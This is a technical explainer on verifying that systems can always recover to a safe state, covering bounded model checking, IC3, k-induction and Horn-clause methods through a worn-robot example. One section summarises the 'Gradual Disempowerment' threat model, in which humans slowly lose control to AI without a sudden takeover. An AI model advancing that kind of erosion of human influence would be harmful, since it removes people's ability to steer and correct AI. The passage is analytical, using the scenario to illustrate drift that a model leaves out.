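Plain unrolling was much faster than doubling on all nine models, partly because the translator could substitute each next-state function into the following step and simplify the result. It can't do this when all steps share one copy of T. Without substitution (the middle column of times), unrolling was only slightly faster than doubling on most of the models. The paths were also short, so doubling had few copies to save. In a recovery check over 1,000 steps, doubling would save far more copies but would also need more quantifier alternations than it did in these examples.

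Doubling saves memory. In *Planning as Quantified Boolean Formula*, Cashmore, Fox and Giunchiglia (2012) used two such encodings to search for plans. The better one includes the midpoints in the path, so it covers twice as many steps with the same number of "for all" variables. With the solver DepQBF, it used about a tenth to a quarter of the memory of a SAT-based planner in each of seven problem domains. Cashmore and colleagues don't consider it competitive in speed.

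These comparisons are old, and QBF solvers have improved since. A newer method keeps the doubling but removes the quantifiers. *Split Transition Power Abstraction for Unbounded Safety* (Blicha, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2022) describes a sequence of formulas. The formula at level m allows every move the system can make in up to 2^m steps, and possibly some it can't. To test for a path of up to 2^(m+1) steps, the solver looks for two such moves that connect the start to the target. If there are none, it uses the proof to tighten the formula for the next level. If there are two, it takes the state where they meet as a midpoint and tests each half at the level below. If a half is impossible, the solver tightens the formula and tries again. At the lowest level, the moves are real steps.

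Blicha and colleagues tested this on 54 programs with long loops. Each program had one version with a reachable error and one without, and the time limit was five minutes per problem.

| | Split version | Original version | Three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 37 | 35 | 17 to 20 |
| Absence of errors proved | 19 | 12 | 6 to 26 |

The method suits triage, where it would search for a path to G instead of a path to an error. It would be a sensible choice for confirming that a recovery of several hundred steps exists, but two of the other methods proved more programs free of errors, so they may be better at showing that a state can't reach G. This method doesn't handle the "for all" in the main recovery query.

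### Larger steps

Another way to shorten the formula is to let one step of the model stand for many. For the robot, the engineer can add a macro-step "back n times", where n is a number that the solver chooses:

1 ≤ n ≤ d, w + n ≤ 1000, d′ = d − n, w′ = w + n

One such macro-step covers every return in the model, and would even if the dock were 800 moves away. With similar macro-steps for staying and moving out, the robot reaches (5, 996) in two macro-steps, by staying 991 times and then moving out five times. A query that allows two macro-steps to reach a state and one to return therefore finds a stranded robot that plain unrolling first finds at depth 996.

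*Integrating Loop Acceleration into Bounded Model Checking* (Frohn and Giesl, 2024) describes a tool that creates such shortcuts automatically. The tool detects a sequence of steps that the system can repeat, then calculates the effect of n repetitions. In the paper's example, an inner loop counts x up to 100, and an outer loop resets x and adds 1 to y until y reaches 100. Plain bounded model checking needs 10,100 steps to reach the error state. With shortcuts for both loops, a bound of 7 is enough.

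One drawback of the shortcuts is that they can turn a linear model into a nonlinear one. If each repetition adds a variable y to x, n repetitions add n × y. Frohn and Giesl's tool handles only integer arithmetic and discards shortcuts that aren't polynomials. It was highly competitive at finding errors, but not at proving that there are none.

Whether a shortcut is exact also matters in a recovery check. Frohn and Giesl allow shortcuts that leave out some of the real behaviour but never add any. On the way out, these omissions are harmless as long as the original single steps remain available. On the way back, they can cause a false alarm, because the solver may miss a recovery. A shortcut that adds behaviour the system doesn't have is worse, since it can hide a stranded robot.

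Macro-steps also change the meaning of k. A return of one macro-step may take 800 moves, so a check with a real deadline must add up the values of n and require the total to be at most k. If the robot must avoid certain places on the way, the macro-step needs a condition that covers all the states it skips.

### Intermediate sets

An engineer can also divide a long recovery into stages. Suppose that from every state in a set A the system can reach a set B within k₁ steps, and that from every state in B it can reach G within k₂ steps. Then from every state in A it can reach G within k₁ + k₂ steps. The engineer checks each stage with a separate query, which needs copies of the transition rule only for that stage's steps.

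For the robot, let A contain the states with d ≤ 5 and d + w ≤ 1000, and let B contain those with d ≤ 3 and d + w ≤ 1000. Two moves lead from A to B, and three more lead to the dock. Without the condition on wear, B would contain (3, 1000), and the second query would fail there, because each stage has to work from every state in its set, whether or not the system can reach that state.

The two queries don't show that every reachable state lies in A. That claim needs a separate proof, and it is false in this model because of the 15 stranded states. The sum of the bounds may also be higher than necessary, for example if a shorter route avoids B.

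*Multiphase Stabilization* (Gouda, 2002) uses a chain of sets to prove that networks recover from faults. Each action belongs to a numbered phase. In stage j of a recovery, only actions of phase j or lower may occur, and they must eventually bring the system into the j-th set and keep it there. In one example, a network builds a tree linking every process to a root, and each process stores its parent and its distance from the root along the tree. Gouda argues that proving three stages separately is easier than proving the whole recovery at once. These stages have no step limits, and the requirement is stricter than recoverability because every fair run must reach the next set.

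Recovering in stages can also work where recovery would otherwise fail. In Gouda's example, a protocol resends messages until it receives an acknowledgement, and a fault can leave misleading messages in the channels. The protocol recovers if the sender first stops sending until the channels are empty. This procedure runs periodically, so it delays normal traffic even when there has been no fault.

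The Semiconductor Engineering article describes a related technique for chips, a counter that increases whenever an event brings a transaction closer to completion. Each counter value acts like an intermediate set, and engineers check that the counter keeps rising. The engineers in the article found it difficult in general to list all the events that should count as progress.

### Coarse and fine time

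In some systems, one part changes quickly and another slowly. The robot can cross its whole range in five moves, while its wear takes 1,000 steps to reach the limit. The engineer can therefore add a coarse step for w ≤ 900 that raises wear by 100 and puts the robot at any distance. The coarse step is exact because 100 moves are more than enough to get from any distance to any other. Reaching (5, 996) then takes 105 steps (nine coarse and 96 ordinary) instead of 996. The ordinary steps are still necessary because, with coarse steps alone, the check would cover only wear values that are multiples of 100 and would miss the ten stranded states with wear below 1000.

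For continuous systems, coarse steps usually cannot be exact. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) divides the state space into cells and builds several layers of the model. In the paper's illustration, the second layer has cells twice as wide and time steps twice as long as the first, and the third doubles both again. Larger cells make the model smaller, but the system can end up in more places after a step, so it is harder to guarantee that it reaches the target.

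Their algorithm begins with the coarsest layer and finds all cells from which a controller can force the system into the target despite disturbances. It then moves to a finer layer but computes steps there only for cells close to those already solved. In the illustration, the target lies beyond a narrow passage. The coarse layers cover the open areas on either side, and the finest layer gets the system through the passage.

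This can save a lot of computation, since the number of cells grows as (1/η)^n for cells of width η in n dimensions. With four dimensions, halving the width multiplies the number of cells by 16. The method may fail to find a recovery that exists, but any recovery it finds also works in the original system at the sampled moments. Behavior between samples needs a separate check. If the recovery has a deadline, the engineer must add up the step lengths rather than count the steps, because a step in the third layer lasts four times as long as one in the first.

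### When a slow recovery is still a failure

Even when triage has shown that a path to G exists, raising k until the check passes is wrong if the system does harm on the way. For example, a robot that leaks oil for 800 moves and then docks has reached G, and G has no condition on leaked oil. Similarly, a chip that answers a request after a very long delay has no deadlock, but it may be useless. Arditi and colleagues list quality-of-service problems alongside deadlocks among the hardest bugs to find in hardware.

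A step limit is only a rough substitute for a limit on harm. Suppose the robot has two ways home. One takes two moves across a busy road, each with a harm of 5, and the other takes six moves along a quiet path, each with a harm of 1. If the total harm may be at most 6, only the quiet path is acceptable. A check with k = 3 passes because the road takes only two moves. If someone closed the road, the check would fail, even though the quiet path would still be open.

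The remedy is to add a variable h that starts at zero when the recovery begins and grows by the harm of each step. The target then becomes "G and h ≤ H", where H is the largest acceptable total harm. With this target and no limit on steps, the restart from a reported state can separate harmful recoveries from those that are merely slow. If harm carries over from one recovery to the next, h must not return to zero, because many small amounts can add up to more than H.

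A system can sometimes stop doing harm long before it has fully recovered. *Self-Stabilizing (f,g)-Alliances with Safe Convergence* applies this idea to networks, where recovery is often slow because the final configuration must meet strict requirements, and safety is not guaranteed in the meantime. An algorithm with safe convergence first reaches a configuration that meets a weaker requirement, usually within a constant number of rounds, and then continues to the full target. For example, a robot might get out of people's way within two moves and take another 50 to reach its dock. The engineer would check the first stage with k = 2 and the second with a larger bound, while requiring the robot to stay out of the way throughout the second stage.

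Even a harmless recovery leaves the system exposed to another fault for as long as it lasts. The 36-second repairs in the example from Huang and colleagues left little time for a second failure. At the same failure rate, another failure would often interrupt repairs that took several hours.

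## When the check passes: slow irreversible drift and proofs for every depth

With k = 5, the robot model passes the recovery check at every depth from 0 to 995 and fails at depth 996, where the robot can be stranded in (5, 996). An engineer who stopped checking at depth 995 would miss this failure.

The table gives the smallest k with which the check passes at each depth.

| Depth | Farthest state | k needed |
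|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 2 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | 3 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | 4 |
| 5 | (5, 5) | 5 |
| 6 to 995 | distance 5, wear equal to the depth | 5 |
| 996 and beyond | distance 5, wear 996 or more | no k is enough |

The required k stays at 5 for 991 depths in a row, and nothing in those results hints at what happens next.

### Why a long plateau proves little

Özkan and Würdemann's method needs a description of all the reachable states. When they don't have one, they compute the smallest k that works for the states reachable within ℓ steps. They prove that each result is at most the true k, and that as ℓ grows the results eventually settle at the true value, or at infinity if no k is enough. But you can't tell from the results alone whether they have settled. For the robot, the result is 5 from ℓ = 5 to ℓ = 995, and then it jumps to infinity.

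Their supply chain has a plateau too. A prototype of their algorithm found that 6 steps are always enough to get the product back in stock, fewer than the 17 they had worked out by hand. For each k, the prototype computed the set of post-disturbance states from which the product can be back in stock within k steps. These sets were identical for k = 3, 4 and 5. At k = 6 the set grew to include states in which one store has two products and there are none elsewhere. Someone who had stopped when the sets stopped changing would have concluded that no number of steps is always enough.

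This doesn't contradict the rule that the recovery regions stop growing permanently once R_(j+1) = R_j. That rule compares complete regions, but the sets in the supply chain contained only states right after a disturbance. The complete regions must still have been growing at k = 3, 4 and 5.

A similar test works for the reachable states of a finite model. If one more step adds no new state, no later step will. The robot reaches new wear values at every depth up to 1000, so with this test the engineer would have continued past depth 996. It is therefore safer to check whether the set of reachable states is still growing than to check whether k is still growing.

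Özkan and Würdemann warn that even this test can fail for infinite systems. They describe an infinite set by its smallest members and count every larger state as included. A step may then add no new smallest member but still produce a larger state, which can have moves that the smaller ones lack. Those moves may later lead to states outside the set.

They also define an upper estimate of k, based on a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. They can compute it for systems whose rules can run backwards, such as Petri nets. If the upper estimate is finite, some k works at every depth.

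### Drift beyond the explored depth

A limit on depth also limits how much drift a check covers. At depth 900, the robot's wear is at most 900, so the check covers none of the last 100 units of its working life.

The engineer can look for drift variables with two small queries per variable, one to check whether any step raises it and one to check whether any step lowers it. Each query needs only one copy of the transition rule. Both queries have solutions for the robot's distance, but only the first has one for its wear, so wear is a drift variable. The queries can miss drift in a variable that partially recovers, such as battery charge that returns each night to a slightly lower maximum. To catch that drift, the engineer has to model the maximum as a separate variable.

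Once the engineer knows the drift variables, the test report can include the range that the check covered, such as "wear 0 to 900 out of 1000", which is more informative than "depth 900".

The engineer can then add the docked robot with every possible amount of wear to the starting states. The check now fails at depth 1 instead of 996, because a robot that starts in (0, 999) can move out to (1, 1000), where it is stranded.

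These extra starting states are legitimate because the robot can reach all of them by waiting at the dock. In other models, some combinations of values may be impossible, such as heavy wear on a robot whose odometer reads zero. A violation that starts in such a state may be a false alarm, so the engineer needs to either find a run that reaches the state or exclude the state.

### Drift that the safe set ignores

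G contains every state with d = 0, including (0, 1000). A robot in that state counts as recovered, although it is worn out and will never leave the dock again. Requiring the robot to stay in G doesn't rule out this case, since a robot that stays at the dock stays in G.

The fix is to include the drift variable in G. A full trip to distance 5 and back adds 10 units of wear, so a robot that is ready for work has d = 0 and w ≤ 990. With this stricter safe set and k = 5, the check first fails at depth 986, where the robot can be in state (5, 986) and would get home with wear 991.

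This failure is real. Nothing in the model reduces wear, so a robot with wear above 990 can never be ready for work again. The engineer can limit the requirement to the robot's first 990 units of wear, or add a step that reduces wear, such as a technician servicing the robot at the dock and resetting its wear to 0. With servicing, a robot at distance 5 may need six steps, five to get home and one for the service. The 15 stranded states still fail, because the robot can't get to the technician.

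### Drift that the model omits

Suppose the engineer had never thought of wear. The model would have six states, one for each distance, and R_5 would contain them all. The check would pass at every depth, and the engineer could prove this, but the proof would hold only for a robot that doesn't wear out.

No solver can find this mistake, whatever the values of n and k, because the formula has no variable for wear. The evidence has to come from outside the model. One way to get it is to list everything each move uses up, such as battery life, tyre tread or space in a log file. Another is to compare the model with records of the real robot. If returns from distance 5 took five moves in January and seven in June, something is changing that the model leaves out.

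A reserve margin gives some protection against what the list misses, but only for losses up to a size that someone guessed in advance. Suppose the software lets the robot stay away from the dock or move further out only if w + d ≤ 995 after the step, which leaves five units in reserve. The robot can then get home even if each move back adds two units of wear instead of one, because w + d ≤ 995 and d ≤ 5 together give w + 2d ≤ 1000. If each move back added three units, the margin would no longer be enough.

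### Loss of human influence as an example

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future through slow drift, without any sudden takeover. They say economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's labour and thinking. As AI takes over this work, people could lose the leverage it gives them, until the loss is "effectively irreversible".

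Short-term measures might not show the loss. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage in which the economy grows fast and people remain wealthy while their share of economic influence shrinks. Countries might have less crime and better public services at the same time. A safe set defined by growth, crime and services would contain every state the system passes through. A long period of stability wouldn't rule out a later decline either. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, but they argue this is because no earlier technology could broadly replace human thinking.

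The ways back also depend on the quantity that drifts, just as the robot's move back depends on its wear. Strikes work because employers need workers, and protests lose force when a state no longer needs its citizens' cooperation. A model in which these moves were equally effective every year would always contain a short path back. Some repairs might also speed up the drift. If the state replaced lost wages with payments, people would keep their income but become dependent on a state that no longer relied on taxes from their work. A check of incomes alone would count this as a recovery.

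A model of this process would have to track influence itself. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, the share of popular culture that people create, and the role of AI in law and policy. The model would also need to describe how these affect one another and at what point people can no longer regain their influence. They list these tipping points as an open research question, so nobody can yet write the transition rule a solver would need.

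*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two scenarios of this kind, including theirs, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In a model, that assumption would be part of the run rule, and the result might change without it.

### Proving that no step leaves R_k

An invariant can show that every reachable state has a way back, however deep it is. Suppose that the starting states are in R_k and that no step leads out of R_k. Then every reachable state is in R_k, so the system is k-step recoverable at every depth. In Bradley, in *Understanding IC3*, the two conditions have the names initiation and consecution:

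initiation: I(s) → s is in R_k

consecution: [s is in R_k ∧ T(s, t)] → t is in R_k

For the robot with k = 5, initiation holds because the robot starts at the dock. Consecution fails because the robot can go from (4, 995), which is in R_5, to (5, 996), which is not. The solver needs one step to find this, while the bounded check needed 996. Fourteen steps lead out of R_5. In nine of them the robot moves out, and in the other five it stays away from the dock for one step too many.

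The query is simplest if the engineer has already computed R_k as a formula. Otherwise, the return can be written out, as in the main recovery query:

there exist s, an input u and inputs v1, ..., vk such that, for all x1, ..., xk,

s gets to G within k steps using v1, ..., vk, and f(s, u) does not get to G within k steps using x1, ..., xk

For k = 5, this formula contains 11 copies of the next-state function. The main query at depth 996 contains 1,001.

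To repair the robot, the engineer can add a rule to its software: the robot may stay away from the dock or move out only if w + d ≤ 1000 still holds after the step. It may always move back, as before. Consecution now holds for every kind of step from a state in R_5:

- If the robot stays at the dock, the new state is in G.
- If it stays away from the dock or moves out, the rule ensures that w + d ≤ 1000.
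- If it moves back, w + d stays the same or the robot reaches the dock.

The robot is therefore 5-step recoverable at every depth, and AG EF G holds. The proof assumes that nothing else moves the robot. If a person might carry a docked robot with wear 998 out to distance 3, that step belongs in the run rule, and consecution fails again.

The engineer should also check that the rule still lets the robot do useful work, since a robot that never leaves its dock is always recoverable. Under this rule, a docked robot with wear up to 990 can still go out to distance 5. If it starts with wear 990, w + d is 1000 when it gets there, and it must turn back at once.

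### Induction failures that start in unreachable states

Consecution covers every state in R_k, whether or not the system can reach it. A failure may therefore start in a state that never occurs, so the property may be true even though the proof fails.

For example, suppose the robot has the new rule and a counter c that goes up by 1 with each outward move and returns to 0 at the dock. When c reaches 3, the robot may not move out. This robot never gets beyond distance 3, so it is 3-step recoverable. But R_3 also contains states with d = 3 and c = 0, and from most of these the robot may move out to distance 4. Consecution therefore fails, even though the robot can never reach these states, because a robot at distance 3 has always made at least three outward moves.

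The failure shows that the proof needs the fact that the distance never exceeds the counter. The condition d ≤ c ≤ 3 holds at the start, and every step preserves it. Adding it to R_3 excludes the unreachable states, and consecution then holds.

Sometimes two such conditions depend on each other. In one of Bradley's examples, x and y both start at 1, and each step replaces both with x + y. Neither "x ≥ 0" nor "y ≥ 1" can be proved alone by induction, because each allows the other variable to be negative. Induction proves the two together without any further conditions.

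The engineer has to check whether the original robot can reach (4, 995). It can, by waiting at the dock for 991 steps and then moving out four times. A simulator can confirm this without a solver. If no such run is apparent, the engineer can run a reachability search while also looking for a condition that excludes the state.

### k-induction

One way to exclude unreachable states is to assume more about the past. This is called k-induction, but its k has nothing to do with the recovery horizon, so the letter j will stand for it here. The proof has two parts:

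1. The first j states of every run from the start are in the set.
2. After any j consecutive states in the set, the next state is in it too.

Part 1 is ordinary bounded model checking, and with j = 1 the method is ordinary induction. A larger j helps when no long sequence of steps inside the set leads to an unreachable state.

k-induction works poorly on the robot with the counter. From an unreachable state with d = 3, c = 0 and no wear, the robot can stay where it is for 995 steps and then move out to distance 4. That gives 996 consecutive states in R_3 followed by one outside it, so the proof succeeds only when j reaches 997. With the condition d ≤ c, j = 1 is enough. Bradley notes that, in general, the necessary length is sometimes small but can be prohibitively large.

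Without wear, the robot could stay in the same state forever, and no j would be enough. The usual solution is to consider only loop-free paths, which never visit a state twice. In *Formal Verification of Safety Properties Using Interpolation and k-induction*, Prince, Rahman and Sheerazuddin (2022) use these paths to decide when the search can stop. In a finite model, this restriction guarantees that some j works if the property is true, although loop-free paths can be extremely long.

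### IC3

IC3 looks for the missing conditions automatically and never unrolls the transition rule. It keeps a sequence of sets F_0, F_1, F_2, ..., where F_0 contains the starting states and F_i contains every state the system can reach in at most i steps, possibly along with others. To prove k-step recoverability, the engineer gives IC3 the states outside R_k as the bad states.

At each stage, IC3 checks whether a single step can lead from the last set to a bad state. If so, it takes the state s where that step begins and tries to show that the system can't reach s so soon. It looks for a short condition that excludes s, holds at the start and still holds after one step from an earlier set. A good condition excludes many other states as well. If IC3 finds none, the solver's answer contains a predecessor of s, and IC3 tries to exclude that state first. If the chain of predecessors leads back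 to the start, the system can reach a bad state.

After each stage, IC3 tests which conditions still hold one step later and copies those to the next set. If two neighbouring sets become equal, no step leaves the states they describe, so the conditions form an invariant and the proof is complete. IC3 can copy interdependent conditions together, as it would have to do with those on x and y.

According to Bradley, bounded model checking often finds bugs faster than IC3, but IC3 has found deep bugs in industrial designs that other formal techniques could not find. The robot's first stranded state is a deep bug. IC3 still has to trace all 996 steps to confirm it, but each query contains only one step.

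### IC3 for branching-time properties

IC3 needs R_k as a formula before it can start. *Incremental, Inductive CTL Model Checking* presents an extension called IICTL, which checks AG EF G directly on finite models, with no limit on depth or recovery time. It works much like the refinement loop, except that both of its searches are unbounded:

1. Find a path from the start to a state outside G that isn't yet known to have a way back. If there is none, the property is true.
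2. Find a path from that state to G. If there is none, the property is false. Otherwise, add the states on the path, and as many similar ones as possible, to those known to have a way back, and return to step 1.

IC3 can run both searches, and when a search finds no path, IC3 provides an invariant as proof. On the original robot, IICTL would eventually reach a state such as (5, 996) and get an invariant showing that no path leads home from there. On the repaired robot, step 1 would eventually find nothing.

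The method depends on adding many states at once, because otherwise it would have to handle nearly every reachable state separately. IICTL does this by trying to drop details from the states on a path. If one of these states has a certain bit set to 1, for example, IICTL checks whether the corresponding states with that bit set to 0 also have a step to a state with a known way back. If they all do, it can drop the bit. This is a "for all, there exists" check, which IICTL performs with a series of ordinary SAT queries instead of a quantified one.

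A state that prevents this may be unreachable and therefore irrelevant. IICTL can skip the reachability check, use a quick but incomplete one, or run IC3 to get a definite answer. The quick check worked best overall, although running IC3 was sometimes worthwhile.

The experiments compared IICTL with VIS, an older tool that represents sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compact kind of graph. They covered 363 properties of 33 models, with a limit of 300 seconds each.

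| | IICTL | VIS, computing reachable states first | VIS without that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 85 | 98 | 102 |
| Properties that no other method solved | 23 | 15 | 1 |
| Total time in seconds | 27,613 | 32,220 | 31,555 |

The totals are close, but the methods often succeeded on different problems, so running both makes sense. The results are preliminary because there was no public collection of branching-time properties from real designs to test on. Also, many of the 363 properties are not about recovery.

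### Existential Horn clauses

For programs with infinitely many states, an engineer can write the whole proof as a set of conditions with blanks and ask a solver to fill them in. Beyene, Popeea and Rybalchenko (2016), in *Efficient CTL Verification via Horn Constraints Solving*, do this for CTL. Their conditions are existential Horn clauses, which are "if ... then" statements that may contain "there exists" after "then". When operation and recovery follow the same rule, their conditions for AG EF G amount to:

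I(s) → Inv(s)

[Inv(s) ∧ T(s, t)] → Inv(t)

[Inv(s) ∧ ¬G(s)] → there exists t such that T(s, t) ∧ Rank(s, t)

Rank is well-founded

The blanks are Inv, an invariant, and Rank, a relation that holds when t is closer to recovery than s. "Well-founded" means that no infinite sequence of states can keep getting closer. The third condition guarantees that every state outside G has a step to a closer state. Since this can't continue forever, some path must reach G.

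For the repaired robot, Inv can be R_5, and Rank(s, t) can mean that t has a smaller distance than s. Each step back makes progress because it reduces the distance by 1. The distance is at most 5, so this also gives the recovery horizon. In general, if Rank comes from a non-negative whole number that is at most k on Inv and falls by at least 1 with each chosen step, the system is k-step recoverable.

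The clauses can also prove recoverability when no fixed k is enough, as with the unlimited counter from the first section. For that counter, Inv can contain every whole number, and Rank can require the absolute value to fall.

Beyene and colleagues illustrate the method with a short program that changes a number in two loops, and they check whether the number can always become positive. In one run the number stays at 0 forever, but from every state a different choice leads to a run in which it rises. AG EF G is therefore true, although a check that required every run to recover would fail.

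Their solver, E-HSF, replaces each "there exists" with a candidate rule for choosing the next state, such as "always move back". It then tests whether the remaining clauses have a solution and uses each failure to rule out candidates. In general, the user must supply a template for these rules. In the experiments, Beyene and colleagues derived the templates from the programs, which already marked every free choice.

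They tested E-HSF on 28 small programs of 29 to 380 lines, based on code from Windows, the database PostgreSQL and a software update system. E-HSF took 52 seconds in total to check all the properties and their negations. The two properties of the form AG EF p, on programs of 43 and 70 lines, took 0.3 seconds each. On the problems where E-HSF and a specialized tool agreed, E-HSF took 48 seconds and the other tool took 149. But finding a solution to such clauses is undecidable in general, so a solver may run forever on a larger program.

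In "CTL* Verification and Synthesis using Existential Horn Clauses", Carelli and Grumberg (2024) extend the approach to CTL*, a logic that includes both CTL and LTL. They prove that their clauses have a solution exactly when the program has the property, although the solver may not find it. Their method can also fill in missing parts of a program. For example, an engineer could leave the condition in the robot's rule blank, as in "stay away from the dock or move out only if ...", and let the solver look for a condition that makes AG EF G true.

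The solver might return a condition that is never true, which would keep the robot at its dock. To prevent this, the engineer has to add a second requirement, for example that a docked robot with wear up to 990 can always reach distance 5. The condition w + d ≤ 1000 meets both requirements.

### Proofs written by AI

Finding invariants used to take experts a lot of time, but AI has greatly reduced this work. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because invented steps do no harm. A small program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

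Several large results followed in 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the AI model Claude wrote it largely autonomously in 11 days. Mathematicians had been working on a formal proof since 2024 and expected their project to take several years.

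Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work had taken experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*).

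These software proofs are also bounded. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they show 239 test programs exiting normally, without crashing, on inputs smaller than 64 MB in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The size limit is generous, but the proofs do not cover larger inputs, just as a check to depth 995 does not cover depth 996. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, covers every exponent above 2.

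Other groups have obtained similar results. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a Linux process running a complete program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. Experts guided the AI models in that project. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026). One of these, post-compromise security, is a kind of recovery property, meaning that a conversation can become secure again after an attacker has stolen its keys.

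For a recovery proof, an AI system could propose the invariant, the ranking and the rule for choosing each return step. A solver can check all of these one step at a time, and a wrong proposal fails the check. This could make proofs for every depth practical for models much larger than the robot model.

But people still have to get the model and the property right. The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the checker assumes without proof. A recovery proof similarly rests on the safe set, the transition rules and the list of variables. If that list leaves out wear, the checker will accept a proof that the robot can always get home, even if wear would eventually prevent it.

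## Choosing k and defending the choice

The recovery horizon k is sometimes a deadline that is part of the requirement. For example, a robot that blocks a fire exit may have to move out of the way within a minute. In other cases there is no deadline. The engineer wants to know whether the system can always return to safety eventually, but has to give the solver a number in place of "eventually". A good reason for choosing k in one case may not apply in the other.

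### Raising k until the check passes

Every state in R_k is also in R_(k+1), so a system that passes with one k passes with every larger k at the same exploration depth. If the model is finite and recoverable, raising k far enough will always produce a pass.

Raising k after a failed check does no harm if k stands in for "eventually". Passes with k = 5 and k = 50 both show that every explored state has a way back. But if k is a deadline, each increase weakens the claim. Suppose the robot's owner wants it home within three moves. The check fails at (4, 4), the engineer raises k to 5, and the check passes at every depth up to 995. The report reads "Bounded model checking verified recoverability to depth 995". That is true of the model, but the robot misses the owner's deadline from a third of the states the check covered. Redefining a step can also hide a longer deadline. If one step stands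 for two moves, the engineer can still report k = 3 when the robot has six moves to get home.

To prevent this, the engineer can write down the deadline in seconds before the first run and keep it separate from any technical bound. The report should also give the smallest k that passes and a state that fails with k − 1. For example, the owner can see from "Passes with k = 5, fails with k = 4 at (5, 5)" that three moves are not enough.

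### The point where a larger k adds nothing

The natural choice for a technical k is the first k for which R_(k+1) = R_k. The system can never return from a state outside this R_k, so a check with this k never flags a state that could return given more steps. For the robot this gives k = 5, while the general bound for finite models, the number of states outside G, would give k = 5,005. With two bits per move, the larger k would put 10,010 bits under "for all" instead of 10.

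The stopping point does not tell us whether the system passes. MINIMALSTEP, the algorithm of Özkan and Würdemann, determines both whether some k works and what the smallest one is. It needs a finite list of the smallest reachable states, a test for whether a state is BAD, and a finite list of the smallest safe states. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Keep only the BAD states from the list of reachable ones. Set k to 0 and the current region to the safe set.
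2. If the current region contains every state on the list, return k.
3. Otherwise, compute the next region by adding all predecessors of the current one.
4. If the region has not grown, report that no k works. If it has, add 1 to k and go back to step 2.

On the original robot, 15 states are still missing from R_5, and R_6 is the same set, so the algorithm reports that no k works. On the repaired robot, whose software keeps w + d at 1000 or below whenever the robot is away from the dock, the algorithm returns 5.

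For an infinite system, the short list is enough because any state smaller in the ordering than a BAD state must also be BAD, and any state larger than one in a region must also be in that region. For every reachable BAD state s, the original list contains a state t that is smaller than or equal to s. Then t is also BAD, so it stays on the list, and if the region contains t, it also contains s.

For the supply chain, the algorithm's answer is 6 steps, far below the 17 worked out by hand. The 17 steps consist of 6 to make six products, 6 to move them to the warehouse, 3 accidents that each lose one product, and 2 to ship two products to the stores, which leaves one product in each place.

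The two numbers differ partly because the 17-step plan works from any current stock, even none, while the 6-step result covers only the states the chain can reach from its starting stock of one product in the warehouse and one in each store. Each of the ten smallest states that can follow a purchase or an accident contains at least three products. If the operator started with less stock, 6 steps might not be enough, so a justification for k = 6 has to mention the starting stock.

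### Whether any k exists

For infinite systems, there may be no k that works. Özkan and Würdemann's algorithm always gives an answer for strongly well-structured systems, in which a larger state can match each step of a smaller one with exactly one step. If the larger state might need several steps, the regions would no longer give exact step counts. Özkan and Würdemann conjecture that, under this weaker condition, it is undecidable whether a given k works and whether any k exists.

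The other assumption is that the list of smallest reachable states is known. This list always exists, but an algorithm can't always compute it. Without further assumptions of this kind, both problems are undecidable even for strongly well-structured systems, so anyone who cites the decidability result should say how they obtained the list. For Petri nets, an algorithm can compute it. It is also often easier to find for systems whose layout stays fixed, such as a supply chain in which goods move but nobody builds new warehouses.

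When the list is not available, the lower and upper estimates of k can still settle the question. If both are 6, then k is 6. If the lower estimate is infinite, no k works. A lower estimate of 0 with an infinite upper estimate leaves every possibility open.

Undecidability means that no single method works for every model, but an engineer can still find a proof for a particular system, for example by using a ranking function.

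### Diameters

A completeness threshold is a bound large enough that a bounded check settles the unbounded question. The two best-known thresholds, the diameter and the recurrence diameter, come from Biere and the other inventors of bounded model checking. The diameter is the length of the longest of all shortest paths from one state to another reachable from it. The recurrence diameter is the length of the longest path that never visits a state twice.

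Abdulaziz and Berger (2021), in *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths*, illustrate the difference between diameter and recurrence diameter with a system of four states in which every state can reach every other in one step. The diameter is 1, but a path can visit all four states without repeating any, so the recurrence diameter is 3. If the system instead had ten true-or-false variables and every state could still reach every other in one step, the diameter would still be 1, but the recurrence diameter would be 1,023.

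Diameters are useful here mainly for choosing the exploration depth n. The system can reach any reachable state in a number of steps no greater than its diameter, so checking every depth up to the diameter covers all of them. The diameter of the recovery rule also gives a valid k, because a shortest path to G can't be longer than that. If every run must return, the bound must come from the recurrence diameter instead, because a run may not follow a shortest path.

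For the robot, both numbers are 1,000. Going from no wear to wear 1,000 takes exactly 1,000 steps, and after that the robot can only repeat its state. The repaired robot first reaches (0, 1000) at depth 1,000, so its check must go to that depth. Checking every depth from 0 to 1,000 with k = 5 decides whether AG EF G holds.

Each value in this table is large enough to serve as a technical k for the robot:

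| Ground for k | Value | Bits under "for all" |
|---|---|---|
| All patterns of the 13 state bits, minus one | 8,191 | 16,382 |
| States outside the safe set | 5,005 | 10,010 |
| Recurrence diameter | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Diameter | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Recovery regions stop growing | 5 | 10 |

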